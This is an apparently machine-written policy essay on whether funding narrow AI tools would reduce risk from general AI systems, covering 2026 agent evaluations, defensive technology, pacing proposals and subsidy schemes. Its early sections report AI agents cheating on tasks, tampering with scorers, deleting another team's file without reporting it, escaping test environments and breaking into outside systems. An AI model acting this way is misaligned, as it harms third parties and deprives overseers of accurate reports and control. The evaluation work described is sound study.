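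*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that labs build agents because customers want them. It also makes the stronger claim that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave like an agent, whether or not its developer intends this. One of its examples is OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix a faulty test. But OpenAI had trained o1 to solve hard problems, and the testers had given it the means to act on a computer. Years of training speech recognition programs to make fewer mistakes have not turned them into agents. The tendency may therefore be a good reason to worry about general problem-solvers but not about most narrow tools.

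### How general systems behaved in 2026

The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often 20 AI models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

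The table combines rates from the tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
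| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. All of them are general-purpose systems, so a buyer can't predict much about an agent's behavior from generality alone. How a developer trains a model probably matters a great deal. Even the lowest rate could cause trouble on a large scale. If a company's agents had 10,000 similar opportunities to cheat each day, a rate of 0.8% would mean 80 incidents. Most everyday tasks, though, probably offer fewer opportunities than scenarios written to catch cheating.

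The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, expresses a common worry. There is some evidence for it, though deleting a colleague's file is far from a catastrophe. InternetUA describes an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. It also reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

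Government testers have seen similar behaviour. All five frontier models in cybersecurity tests by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the testers asked the models about the cheating afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time. AISI counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Another AI model checks the record of each run for cheating and may miss some cases, so AISI treats its counts as minimums.

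Some of the misbehaviour has affected real computers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems during security tests. The testers had deliberately switched off the models' usual safeguards, but a set-up error had left the models connected to the internet. In a separate British test, in which the testers deliberately provided internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents running on OpenAI's models did so too.

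The letter to Congress on Calvin's list blamed incidents of this kind on a faulty set-up rather than misaligned goals, but Anthropic later backed away from it. A faulty set-up cannot explain the British case. In its later account, Anthropic also blames poor operational security, but adds that the models were willing to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task". Giving a general agent a narrow job is therefore not enough to make it behave like a narrow tool, because it keeps all its other abilities.

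Narrow systems also cheat, and narrowness limits the damage from cheating more reliably than it prevents it. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race. However, the program could not affect anything outside the game.

Evidence on the largest risks is harder to get. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. The reviewers, from the evaluation group METR, thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and to a lesser extent because of Anthropic's training and safeguards. But they called the report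 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing. Anthropic shared much more private data for a second review, which covered the risks from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

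Perhaps the best safety argument for narrow tools is that they can improve without gaining dangerous abilities. A better program for reading mammograms will find more tumours, but it still won't be able to break into a computer. A general agent may gain many dangerous abilities as it improves, so evaluators can't rely on an earlier judgement that it was safe because it couldn't do much, and have to start again with each release.

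### An attempt to remove one ability

A developer could try to keep a general model's useful abilities and remove the dangerous ones. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the Chinese lab Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, amid growing fear that autonomous AI would speed up hacking. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, so it removed material related to cyberattacks from its training data.

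In Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The failure rate doubled, but the model kept most of its hacking ability. The released version still solved far more tasks than the previous model, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%.

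The likely reason is that finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as fixing one. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises major advances in coding, and the model scored 65.7% on one test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A company that wants to sell a model that programs well cannot remove much more of the knowledge a hacker needs. Michaud and colleagues ran into a related problem when they tried to isolate a language model's skill in Python.

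Moonshot's result may understate what is possible. K3.1 Pro is an upgrade of K3, so it could have kept anything K3 had learned about attacks. A developer that filtered the data for a new model from the beginning might do better. But anyone who downloads an open model can train it further and perhaps restore what the developer took out. As Aguirre points out in Keep The Future Human, people can probably remove the safety measures from any powerful system that a developer releases for modification. A model trained only to transcribe speech doesn't need safety measures to prevent its use for hacking.

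### Harm that narrow tools do

Narrow tools can do serious harm even when they work as designed and stay under human control. Some are dangerous because people can misuse their output. Software that predicts which molecules are poisonous helps chemists avoid them when developing medicines, but the same predictions could help someone who wanted a poison. For this kind of misuse, a specialised tool may be more worrying than a general assistant that is worse at chemistry.

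Other tools do harm by making ordinary errors about very many people. Suppose a welfare agency uses software to score a million claimants for fraud, and 1% of them are committing it. The software flags 90% of the fraudsters and only 5% of the honest claimants. It therefore flags 9,000 fraudsters and 49,500 honest people, so about 85% of those flagged have done nothing wrong. If the agency stops payments to everyone flagged, tens of thousands of families lose income because of a tool that does one job and has no autonomy.

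Surveillance tools can do the most harm when they make no errors. A government that wants to punish everyone who attended a protest needs accurate face recognition. Armies can use software to suggest targets and have an officer approve each one. This satisfies Karnofsky's condition that a person makes the decision, but an officer who has a minute for each case may approve nearly every target.

Aguirre's three properties are meant to describe the risk that people lose control of an AI system. They don't cover cases like the welfare agency and the army, which control their systems but use them badly. A programme that funded narrow tools for safety would have to consider what each tool is for, because face recognition and captioning would both pass a test for narrowness.

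### Models and their surroundings

Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate puts too much weight on the model. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a model asked to write a persuasive email. The text could be the same whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so the model cannot distinguish between them. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most of the defences elsewhere, such as in filters on incoming mail. For the same reason, they favour limiting an AI system's permissions, monitoring it, and having ways to stop it quickly.

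Gray Swan's storage scenario shows how this could work. The agent could delete another team's file because it had permission. If the company had let it delete only its own team's files, the same agent would have done no damage, even with its tendency to cheat. Epic's failed sepsis tool also supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The tool was very narrow, and testing it better in hospitals before doctors relied on it would have protected patients more than making it more or less general.

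Their approach works less well for systems that can get around the limits. In July, OpenAI's agents left a test environment they were supposed to stay inside. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that the methods engineers already use to control other complex systems will continue to work for AI if people keep improving them. METR's reviewers were less sure that present methods would even reveal a growing danger. The disagreement is mostly about future systems, and the incidents of 2026 do not settle it because testers had switched off some safeguards that customers would normally have.

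Captioning software will not look for flaws in its own permissions, so a company that uses it has to guard only against mistakes and misuse. The narrow tool is therefore the safer choice for a harmless job that both kinds of system can do well. Much of that advantage disappears if the "narrow" product is a general agent behind a simple interface, with access to the customer's email and files.

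## Would funding narrow tools reduce the risk from general ones?

Even if narrow tools are safer, funding more of them reduces the danger from general systems only if it affects how fast those systems advance, how widely people use them, or how much damage they can do. For example, funding a captioning program that can't hack computers doesn't by itself stop someone else's agent from hacking them.

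Funding narrow tools could reduce the risk from general ones in four ways. Narrow tools could draw money, engineers and computing power away from frontier labs, or win over some of the labs' customers. They could protect people against harm from general systems. They could also persuade governments that restricting general systems would not mean giving up the benefits of AI.

### Taking resources from frontier labs

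Suppose a campaign persuaded investors to move $5 billion from general systems to narrow tools. This would transform some narrow fields, since education technology companies raised only $1.44 billion in 2025. But private investors put $344.7 billion into AI that year, so $5 billion is about 1.5% of the total, and the total was growing by 127.5% a year. If investors divert a share s of the money, and investment grows steadily at a yearly rate g, the total reaches any given level later by

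delay = −ln(1 − s) / ln(1 + g) years.

With s = 0.0145 and g = 1.275, the delay is 0.018 years, so the diversion would cancel about six and a half days of growth.

This calculation assumes that every dollar comes out of investment in general systems and that nobody replaces it. The second assumption is doubtful. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out that when success brings large financial rewards, other investors may replace those who leave. If four fifths of the $5 billion came from property or bonds instead, or if other investors replaced that much of it, the delay would be little more than a day.

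The calculation also treats all $344.7 billion as money for general systems, although some of it went to narrow tools. If only the $143.2 billion for infrastructure, models, research and governance is counted, the delay is about 16 days at the same growth rate.

The growth rate affects the delay even more. If investment were growing by 20% a year, the original diversion would delay it by about a month, so diverting money would have more effect after the boom had slowed. At the 2025 growth rate, even halving investment would delay it by only ten months. Diverting $5 billion every year would not lengthen the delay either, because $5 billion would be a shrinking share of a growing total.

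Losing a week's growth in investment would also probably delay technical progress by less than a week, because a lab with slightly less money can cut its least useful spending, and its researchers can keep improving their methods on the chips they already have. Anthropic recently delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

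Diverting people or chips could matter more than diverting money. A lab that lost fifty of its best researchers could not quickly replace them, however much money it had raised. But a captioning company rarely needs those researchers and would have trouble matching their pay. When chips are scarce, toolmakers that use them leave fewer for labs, but most narrow tools need few chips. Forethought adds that new tools could speed up AI as a whole by attracting publicity and investment. For tools that are peripheral to AI progress, such as negotiation software, it expects the net effect on the pace of AI to be very small.

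Slower progress might not be safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that smaller budgets can make the AGI race more dangerous when few firms are competing.

### Competing for the labs' customers

Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* uses the term "substitute technology" for one that provides the same benefit as a risky technology with less risk. Solar power, for example, is a substitute for coal. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled, so ten doublings cut it to about a tenth. Early buyers, many of them subsidised, therefore helped make solar power cheap for later buyers.

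Narrow AI tools could become cheaper too, but they are weaker substitutes. A unit of solar electricity does everything a unit of coal electricity does, whereas a captioning tool replaces a general assistant for only one job. Suppose a law firm pays $100,000 a year for a general assistant that does ten jobs, and narrow tools take over two of them. The lab that sells the assistant might lose $20,000 a year if the firm pays by use, but it loses nothing if the firm pays a flat subscription. The firm would cancel the subscription only when it had good replacements for nearly everything the assistant did.

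Subsidising narrow tools could even increase frontier labs' revenue. Suppose a government gives $1 billion to companies whose products run on the labs' models, and the companies spend $300 million of it on fees to the labs. If the products take $200 million of business away from the labs' own assistants, the labs' revenue still rises by $100 million. The government could avoid this by paying only for tools that run on small, freely available models, though some tools would then work less well.

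Spending on a narrow tool can also help general systems in less visible ways. Developers improve a tool by training it to score well on a test of its task. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* warns in a footnote that this sometimes improves performance on other tasks. For example, a public test of medical reasoning might help a frontier lab more than a small medical company. Forethought would prefer tests whose benefits stay mostly within the intended task.

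Losing some customers to narrow tools might not slow the labs much. Much of their funding depends on what investors expect future systems to earn, and an investor who expects AGI to do most office work won't withdraw because a lab has lost some captioning sales. Narrow tools would threaten the labs more if they did well in coding, where businesses spend the most on AI, but coding is also where customers most want general agents.

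### Building defences

Defensive tools can reduce risk without slowing the labs or taking their customers. If a hospital fixes the flaws in its software, the software will be harder for an AI agent to break into, no matter which company built the agent or how much it cost. This makes defence the most promising of the four channels.

The idea behind funding narrow tools to reduce this risk is differential technology development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival and discussed again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) defines it as changing the relative timing of new technologies to reduce a particular risk. Governments and other funders would delay technologies that increase risk and bring forward those that reduce it.

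Bostrom also suggested that if scientific work continues, people will eventually develop every important capability that technology makes possible. If he is right, society can't avoid dangerous inventions forever, but it can influence which other technologies exist when they arrive. Sandberg imagines a history in which people invented vaccines before they made long sea voyages. Europeans might then have reached the Americas without causing epidemics.

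Besides substitutes, two kinds of technology can reduce risk. A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself. For example, in the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks so that nobody could use them without a code. A defensive technology leaves the danger as it is but limits the harm. For example, cryptographers are developing encryption that quantum computers can't break, because a powerful enough quantum computer would break much of the encryption in use today. If banks and hospitals switch before someone builds such a computer, it will do much less damage.

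Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has promoted a version of this called defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues for speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves, as long as they do not concentrate power. He worries that a central authority set up to protect people can itself endanger them.

Buterin illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. People own pocket air testers, and a software update lets the testers detect the new virus soon after scientists publish its genetic sequence. Buildings already filter their air heavily. About 60% of people wear masks when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, which is enough that each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, and the outbreak dies away. This defence works even if every measure is imperfect and nobody identifies or stops whoever may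 have made the virus.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI products. It recommends three groups of them:

- tools that help people understand what is happening, such as forecasting and fact-checking systems
- tools that help rivals cooperate, such as software that checks whether countries are keeping to a treaty without revealing their secrets
- tools aimed at one danger, such as systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA or detect an outbreak early

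Companies will build many of these tools anyway, so extra funding might bring the most profitable ones forward by only weeks or months. Forethought thinks tools with less commercial appeal could arrive many months or even years sooner. It suggests collecting data for them, designing tests of their performance, persuading AI companies to give them computing power, and making them easier to use.

Speeding up a defensive tool by a few months could matter if it means the tool arrives before the threat. Suppose AI agents that can break into hospital computers will be widely available in June, and software that repairs the flaws they exploit will be ready in August. Bringing the software forward by three months would protect hospitals before the attacks begin. If the software were due two years after the agents, bringing it forward by three months would still leave hospitals exposed for 21 months.

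The gains can also disappear. Forethought accepts that a company might have built the same tool soon afterwards, or that better general models might make it obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. It therefore favours work that commercial firms neglect and resources that will outlast a particular model, such as good datasets. The best targets resemble the most plausible cases of underfunding in captioning, where the missing resource is often a collection of recordings that any developer could use.

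A defence must also reach the people who need it. According to Sandberg, the American military resented the locks on nuclear weapons, adopted them slowly, and may have deliberately set some of the codes to all zeros. A program that finds flaws in hospital software achieves little if the hospital has no staff to install the fixes. The program may also help attackers who get it first.

Sandberg expects this approach to work best when a tool acts directly on the problem and spreads easily. DNA screening is a good example, because blocking a dangerous order keeps the buyer from receiving the material. A forecasting tool works less directly, since it must be accurate, officials must believe it, and they must then make a better decision than they would have made without it.

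Little research has measured how much defensive AI tools reduce catastrophic risk. Forethought gives reasons to expect benefits but no measured effects, and *d/acc* names Community Notes, which lets users of a social media site add context to misleading posts, as a success without giving figures. Researchers could measure some of the intermediate steps. For example, they could send harmless test orders to DNA suppliers and count how many a new screening program catches that the old one missed, or record how many days hospitals take to repair a newly discovered flaw with and without an AI tool.

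Even a small reduction in risk would justify the cost. At Jones's value of $10 million per life, $5 billion is worth spending if it prevents 500 expected deaths. Among 340 million Americans, that is a reduction in each person's risk of death of about 1 in 680,000. Jones also notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its national income during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. However, a tool that never gets used would not meet even this low threshold.

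The argument for defence applies to only some narrow tools. Captioning helps people who are hard of hearing, but it does not protect against a cyberattack or an engineered virus. Some defences are also not narrow. Forethought's proposals include automating research on AI safety, which would probably require very capable general systems. Similarly, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), expects in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the same AI systems that create the danger will be among the best tools for defending against it.

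A fund for reducing risk should therefore choose projects by the threat they address rather than by how narrow they are. Private investors may fund such projects too. According to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, the startup incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme for companies inspired by Buterin's ideas.

### Persuading governments

One objection to restricting general AI is that people would lose the medicines and scientific discoveries it could bring. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre answers that society can get nearly everything it wants from controllable tools. He argues that physics and medicine already have human experts, so giving those experts better tools could achieve much of what people hope to get from millions of artificial ones, although some cures would take longer.

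Aguirre wants the American government to demonstrate this with a project on the scale of the Apollo program. It would fund secure chips, software with mathematical proofs of safety, and the use of AI in science. If the project produced important treatments, legislators could restrict general systems without seeming to reject all of AI's benefits.

Good substitutes can make a harmful technology easier to restrict. Governments found it easier to phase out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer because there were replacements, but those replacements did much the same jobs as the originals. A successful program for reading mammograms shows that one benefit of AI doesn't require a general system, but a sceptical minister could reasonably ask about the thousands of other benefits. Many successful narrow tools also start from a general model, so the same program might convince the minister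 that general models are worth having.

People also oppose restrictions for reasons other than concern about losing the benefits. Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a halt to AI development: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Even perfect narrow tools would remove only the second reason. A government worried mainly about China would still want to know whether China had agreed to the same limits.

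A programme for narrow tools could even weaken the case for regulation. Forethought says that nearly everyone can support speeding up useful technology, whereas slowing risky technology creates opponents. That is a practical advantage, but a government under public pressure could take the easier option by announcing a $5 billion fund, saying that it had dealt with AI safety, and leaving frontier labs alone.

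There is no direct evidence that this would happen, and a government can fund tools and regulate at the same time. Still, Sandbrink and colleagues say their approach does not replace broader regulation of technology.

### Slowing general systems directly

Buterin was especially persuaded by the criticism that defensive acceleration may take too long. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there may be too little time to build good defences, in which case people would also have to slow the dangerous systems. Several recent proposals try to slow them directly.

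In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His November essay proposed laws based on five principles. Frontier labs would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. A speed limit would prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement, and the government would help manage the pace of development more generally.

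Under the speed limit, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve the abilities of future models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence. Their estimate and Lifland's are not independent, because both used models built by the AI Futures Project. The table lists both estimates alongside the diversion calculation.

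| Action | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Moving $5 billion to narrow tools | Growth of private AI investment | About a week |
| Delaying one lab's pretraining by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model in AI research | AI that can fully automate AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
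| The same 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| Waiting 60–90 days | AI that can fully automate AI research | About 2 months |
| Waiting 60–90 days | AI that can do nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The first row measures investment and the others measure capabilities, so they are not directly comparable. But if losing a week of investment growth sets capabilities back by no more than a week, even a 14-day waiting period would delay powerful AI by more than the $5 billion diversion would. The waiting period has a larger effect than the pretraining delay because it applies to one model after another. Gould and Bostock explain that its effect is still limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland's figures for the 60–90-day wait also generously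 assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

Amodei thinks even six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei is discussing a company's position in the race and Lifland is discussing when dangerous AI arrives. A voluntary delay could also influence other companies. The researchers who developed the AGI race model told UChicago Harris that if one firm convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its rivals should slow down too. But six weeks is a short commitment, and it is too early to tell whether any rival will follow.

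Others think these measures fall far short. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not add that much time. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, which would probably require an agreement with China, and wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

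Buterin would start by making users liable for damage their AI does, along with the companies that supply or develop it. He also suggests extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, which would give them a strong reason to secure it and so create paying customers for defensive tools.

If liability were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved them each week. This could provide far more time than any plausible shift of investment to narrow tools, but manufacturers would have to build the system into the chips before an emergency.

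Direct limits on frontier AI are hard to impose. Sandberg concludes from past attempts to control technology that bans work best when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority can enforce the rules. Frontier AI needs enormous data centres, which makes a ban easier to enforce, but many companies and governments want it badly, and no single authority covers them all. Anyone can fund a defensive tool without waiting for them to agree on limits.

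Slowing general systems and building defences are also more effective together. Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in 12 months and the defence against it in 15. A waiting period that delays the capability by two months leaves one month without protection, and so does a grant that brings the defence forward by two months. If a government does both, the defence arrives in month 13, one month before the capability.

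This works only if slowing the general system does not also delay the defence, as it could if the defence is built on the same system. Amodei's waiting period partly avoids this problem because it restricts using a new model to build more capable ones, but not to find and repair flaws in hospital software.

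## Incentives that could correct the gap

A waiting period for frontier labs would slow general systems but would not fund narrow tools such as captioning software. A government that wants more narrow tools has to make them cheaper to develop, make them more profitable to sell, or require someone to buy them. Drug policy has long used such incentives, though only part of that experience applies to software.

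### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A drug for a rare disease and a captioning tool for unusual speech both have few users and a high fixed cost, and both are cheap to copy. Grabowski, in *Increasing R&D incentives for neglected diseases*, explains that a rival can duplicate a drug for a small fraction of what its developer spent, so drug companies depend heavily on patents. In a 1987 survey of 130 industries that he cites, drugs scored 6.5 out of 7 for the importance of product patents, and computers scored 3.4. The survey is old and covers computers rather than apps, but patents probably also protect software less well than they protect drugs, because a rival can write a different program that does the same job.

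A company also needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a new drug, so Congress could tie rewards to that approval. A captioning app needs no approval, so no official confirms that it works or can keep a competitor off the market. Tools that read mammograms are an exception because regulators treat them as medical devices.

Software costs can also fall much faster. Santoro (2026) describes how Insilico Medicine used AI to go from choosing a biological target to a drug candidate in about 18 months, for roughly $2.6 million, when that work used to take four to six years. But clinical trials cost far more than discovery, and AI has not made them cheaper. The Orphan Drug Act's tax credit applies to trials, so Santoro thinks cheaper discovery changes little about the credit.

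Most software outside medicine has no equivalent of a clinical trial, so nearly all of its development cost can fall. In the earlier captioning example, a new general model cut the cost from $20 million to $2 million. A fixed reward based on the original cost would then be ten times too large, while a percentage credit would at least shrink with the cost.

### Devices for rare diseases

Medical devices are a closer parallel, and software can count as one. Dooms, O'Connor and colleagues (2026) note in *Medical device development and innovation for rare and pediatric populations* that mainly small and medium-sized companies make devices for rare diseases, and that they often change a device after launch.

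In 1990 Congress created the Humanitarian Device Exemption, which now covers devices for conditions that affect no more than 8,000 Americans a year. According to FDA's *Getting a Humanitarian Use Device to Market*, a company has to show only that its device has a probable benefit, rather than prove that it is effective, and the review takes 75 days instead of 180. In return, only hospitals and clinics with an ethics board may use the device.

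The company also cannot make a profit unless the device is for children, or for a condition that children do not get or get too rarely to study. FDA's *Humanitarian Device Exemption* explains that even then, the company must stop making a profit for the year once it has sold enough devices for 8,000 patients.

Dooms and colleagues count 87 such devices since 1997. *FDA provides transparency and clarity on the HDE pathway* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2019) reports 76 by September 2019, so progress has been slow. Orphan drugs have had far more approvals, with 882 designations leading to approvals in the Act's first forty years. But the limit for drugs is 200,000 patients, so many more products could qualify.

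In *Orphan medical devices*, Akodad, Haon and colleagues (2026) blame weak revenue. Getting a high-risk device to market can cost more than €10 million, and American insurers do not have to pay for an exempted device. Insurers hesitate to cover a device with little evidence that it works, so sales stay low and the company has no reason to pay for better evidence.

The exemption has worked better where a company could expect to make a profit. Medtronic's Melody heart valve, which helps children with a rare heart defect, received the exemption in 2010, three years after Congress allowed profits on children's devices. The company then collected the evidence for full approval, which came in 2015.

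An exemption also helps only if the ordinary rules are a serious obstacle. NIH's *Humanitarian Use Devices* (2023) warns that a humanitarian device exemption can take more effort than the normal route for moderate-risk devices. A captioning app faces no review, so the government has nothing to waive.

When a small market fails, people who already rely on its devices can also lose support. The manufacturer of Argus II, a retinal implant for people with an inherited form of blindness, stopped making it in 2019 and cut most of its operations the next year. The 300 to 350 people who had the implant were left without assured maintenance or software updates until 2023. A captioning company could abandon its users in the same way by switching off its servers. A funder could prevent this fairly cheaply by requiring the company to deposit its model and code with someone who could keep them running.

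### What a tax credit buys

Suppose narrow tools cost $20 million each to develop and companies would build 80 of them without help. If a 25% tax credit raises the number to 100, the government pays $5 million towards each tool, or $500 million in total, and gets 20 tools that would not otherwise exist. That is $25 million per extra tool, more than a tool costs to develop.

The result depends on how many projects are inframarginal:

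cost per extra tool = credit per tool ÷ (1 − share that companies would have built anyway).

| Tools built without the credit | Extra tools, if the total is 100 | Public cost per extra tool |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | $25 million |
| 75 | 25 | $20 million |
| 60 | 40 | $12.5 million |
| 40 | 60 | $8.3 million |

Yin estimates that companies would have run about 60% of the trials subsidised under the Orphan Drug Act anyway, which corresponds to the third row of the table. Nobody has a comparable estimate for narrow AI tools. Companies already build captioning tools for clear English without a subsidy, so a credit for captioning in general would probably belong near the top of the table. A credit limited to captioning dysarthric speech might belong near the bottom.

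These figures measure government spending, which differs from the cost to society because payments for projects that companies would have funded anyway only move money from taxpayers to companies. Society's cost is the $20 million of work that goes into each extra tool, plus any damage from higher taxes. If each dollar of tax does 30 cents of damage elsewhere in the economy, raising the $500 million adds $7.5 million per extra tool in the first row and $2.5 million in the last. For society to break even, an extra tool would therefore have to be worth at least $27.5 million in the first row and $22.5 million in the last.

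Grants can avoid some of the waste because officials choose the projects. If they could identify the 20 tools that needed help, $5 million for each would be enough, or $100 million in total. In practice they would often guess wrong, since every applicant has a reason to say it cannot go ahead without the money. But grants also reach charities and new companies that owe no tax and gain nothing from an ordinary tax credit.

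Grants were probably decisive for the titanium rib, an implant for children with malformed chests. According to the National Academies, a patient organisation provided the first funding, an FDA programme supported the clinical studies, and two manufacturers took part out of interest in children's health rather than for profit. The FDA approved the device under the humanitarian exemption in 2004.

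Subsidies for computing power are less well targeted. Beijing's city government has committed 100 million yuan a year to subsidize computing for companies working with large AI models. In Qian and colleagues' economic model, such subsidies help consumers only when computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap. They can also raise the profits of the company that supplies the general model, so a subsidy meant for toolmakers may partly benefit a frontier lab.

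### Purchase commitments

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy or subsidise a future product from any company that meets set requirements. The best-known one was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, and Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, launched the scheme in 2009.

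*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) explains how it worked. A company agreed to supply the vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. Countries needed an estimated 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million a year, as Pfizer and GSK each did at first, could claim 15% of the fund, or $225 million. It received this money as an extra payment on its early doses. At $3.50 extra per dose, the money would last for about 64 million of the 300 million doses in the contract. The company would get only the capped price for the rest.

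The fund tied each company's share to the amount it promised to supply, because a simple subsidy per dose would have let a company with no competitors build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, only more slowly.

By 2020 the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. According to Gavi, poorer countries began using them about a year after rich countries, rather than the typical ten. Gavi spent $3.3 billion on the vaccines in addition to the $1.5 billion, bringing the total to about $6,900 per life saved. That is very cheap if the children would not have been vaccinated otherwise.

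Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the scheme, accept that nobody knows what would have happened without it. They compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. Coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine in poorer countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster. If it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. A comparison with a single vaccine cannot rule out other causes, and according to the final evaluation published by Gavi, it is plausible that demand would have been high anyway.

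The evaluation found no evidence that the pneumococcal commitment sped up the development of new vaccines. The first two were already in late trials when donors made their pledge. The commitment did give manufacturers enough confidence to expand supply. But a captioning program needs no factory, so a commitment to buy captions would have to persuade someone to develop a tool, which is the effect the evaluators did not find. Kremer and colleagues think a commitment for a more distant goal might bring larger benefits, but the pneumococcal scheme did not test this.

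The scheme's critics also objected to the price. The MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of Médecins Sans Frontières, argued that the designers knew too little about manufacturers' costs and could have offered less. Kremer and colleagues agree that at least one company would probably have accepted a lower price, but they reply that wasting some money is better than risking leaving children without a vaccine. They calculate that $3.50 was better than $2 even if there was only a 4% risk that companies would refuse the lower price. This argument is weaker for most narrow tools, such as better captions, because delaying them rarely causes deaths.

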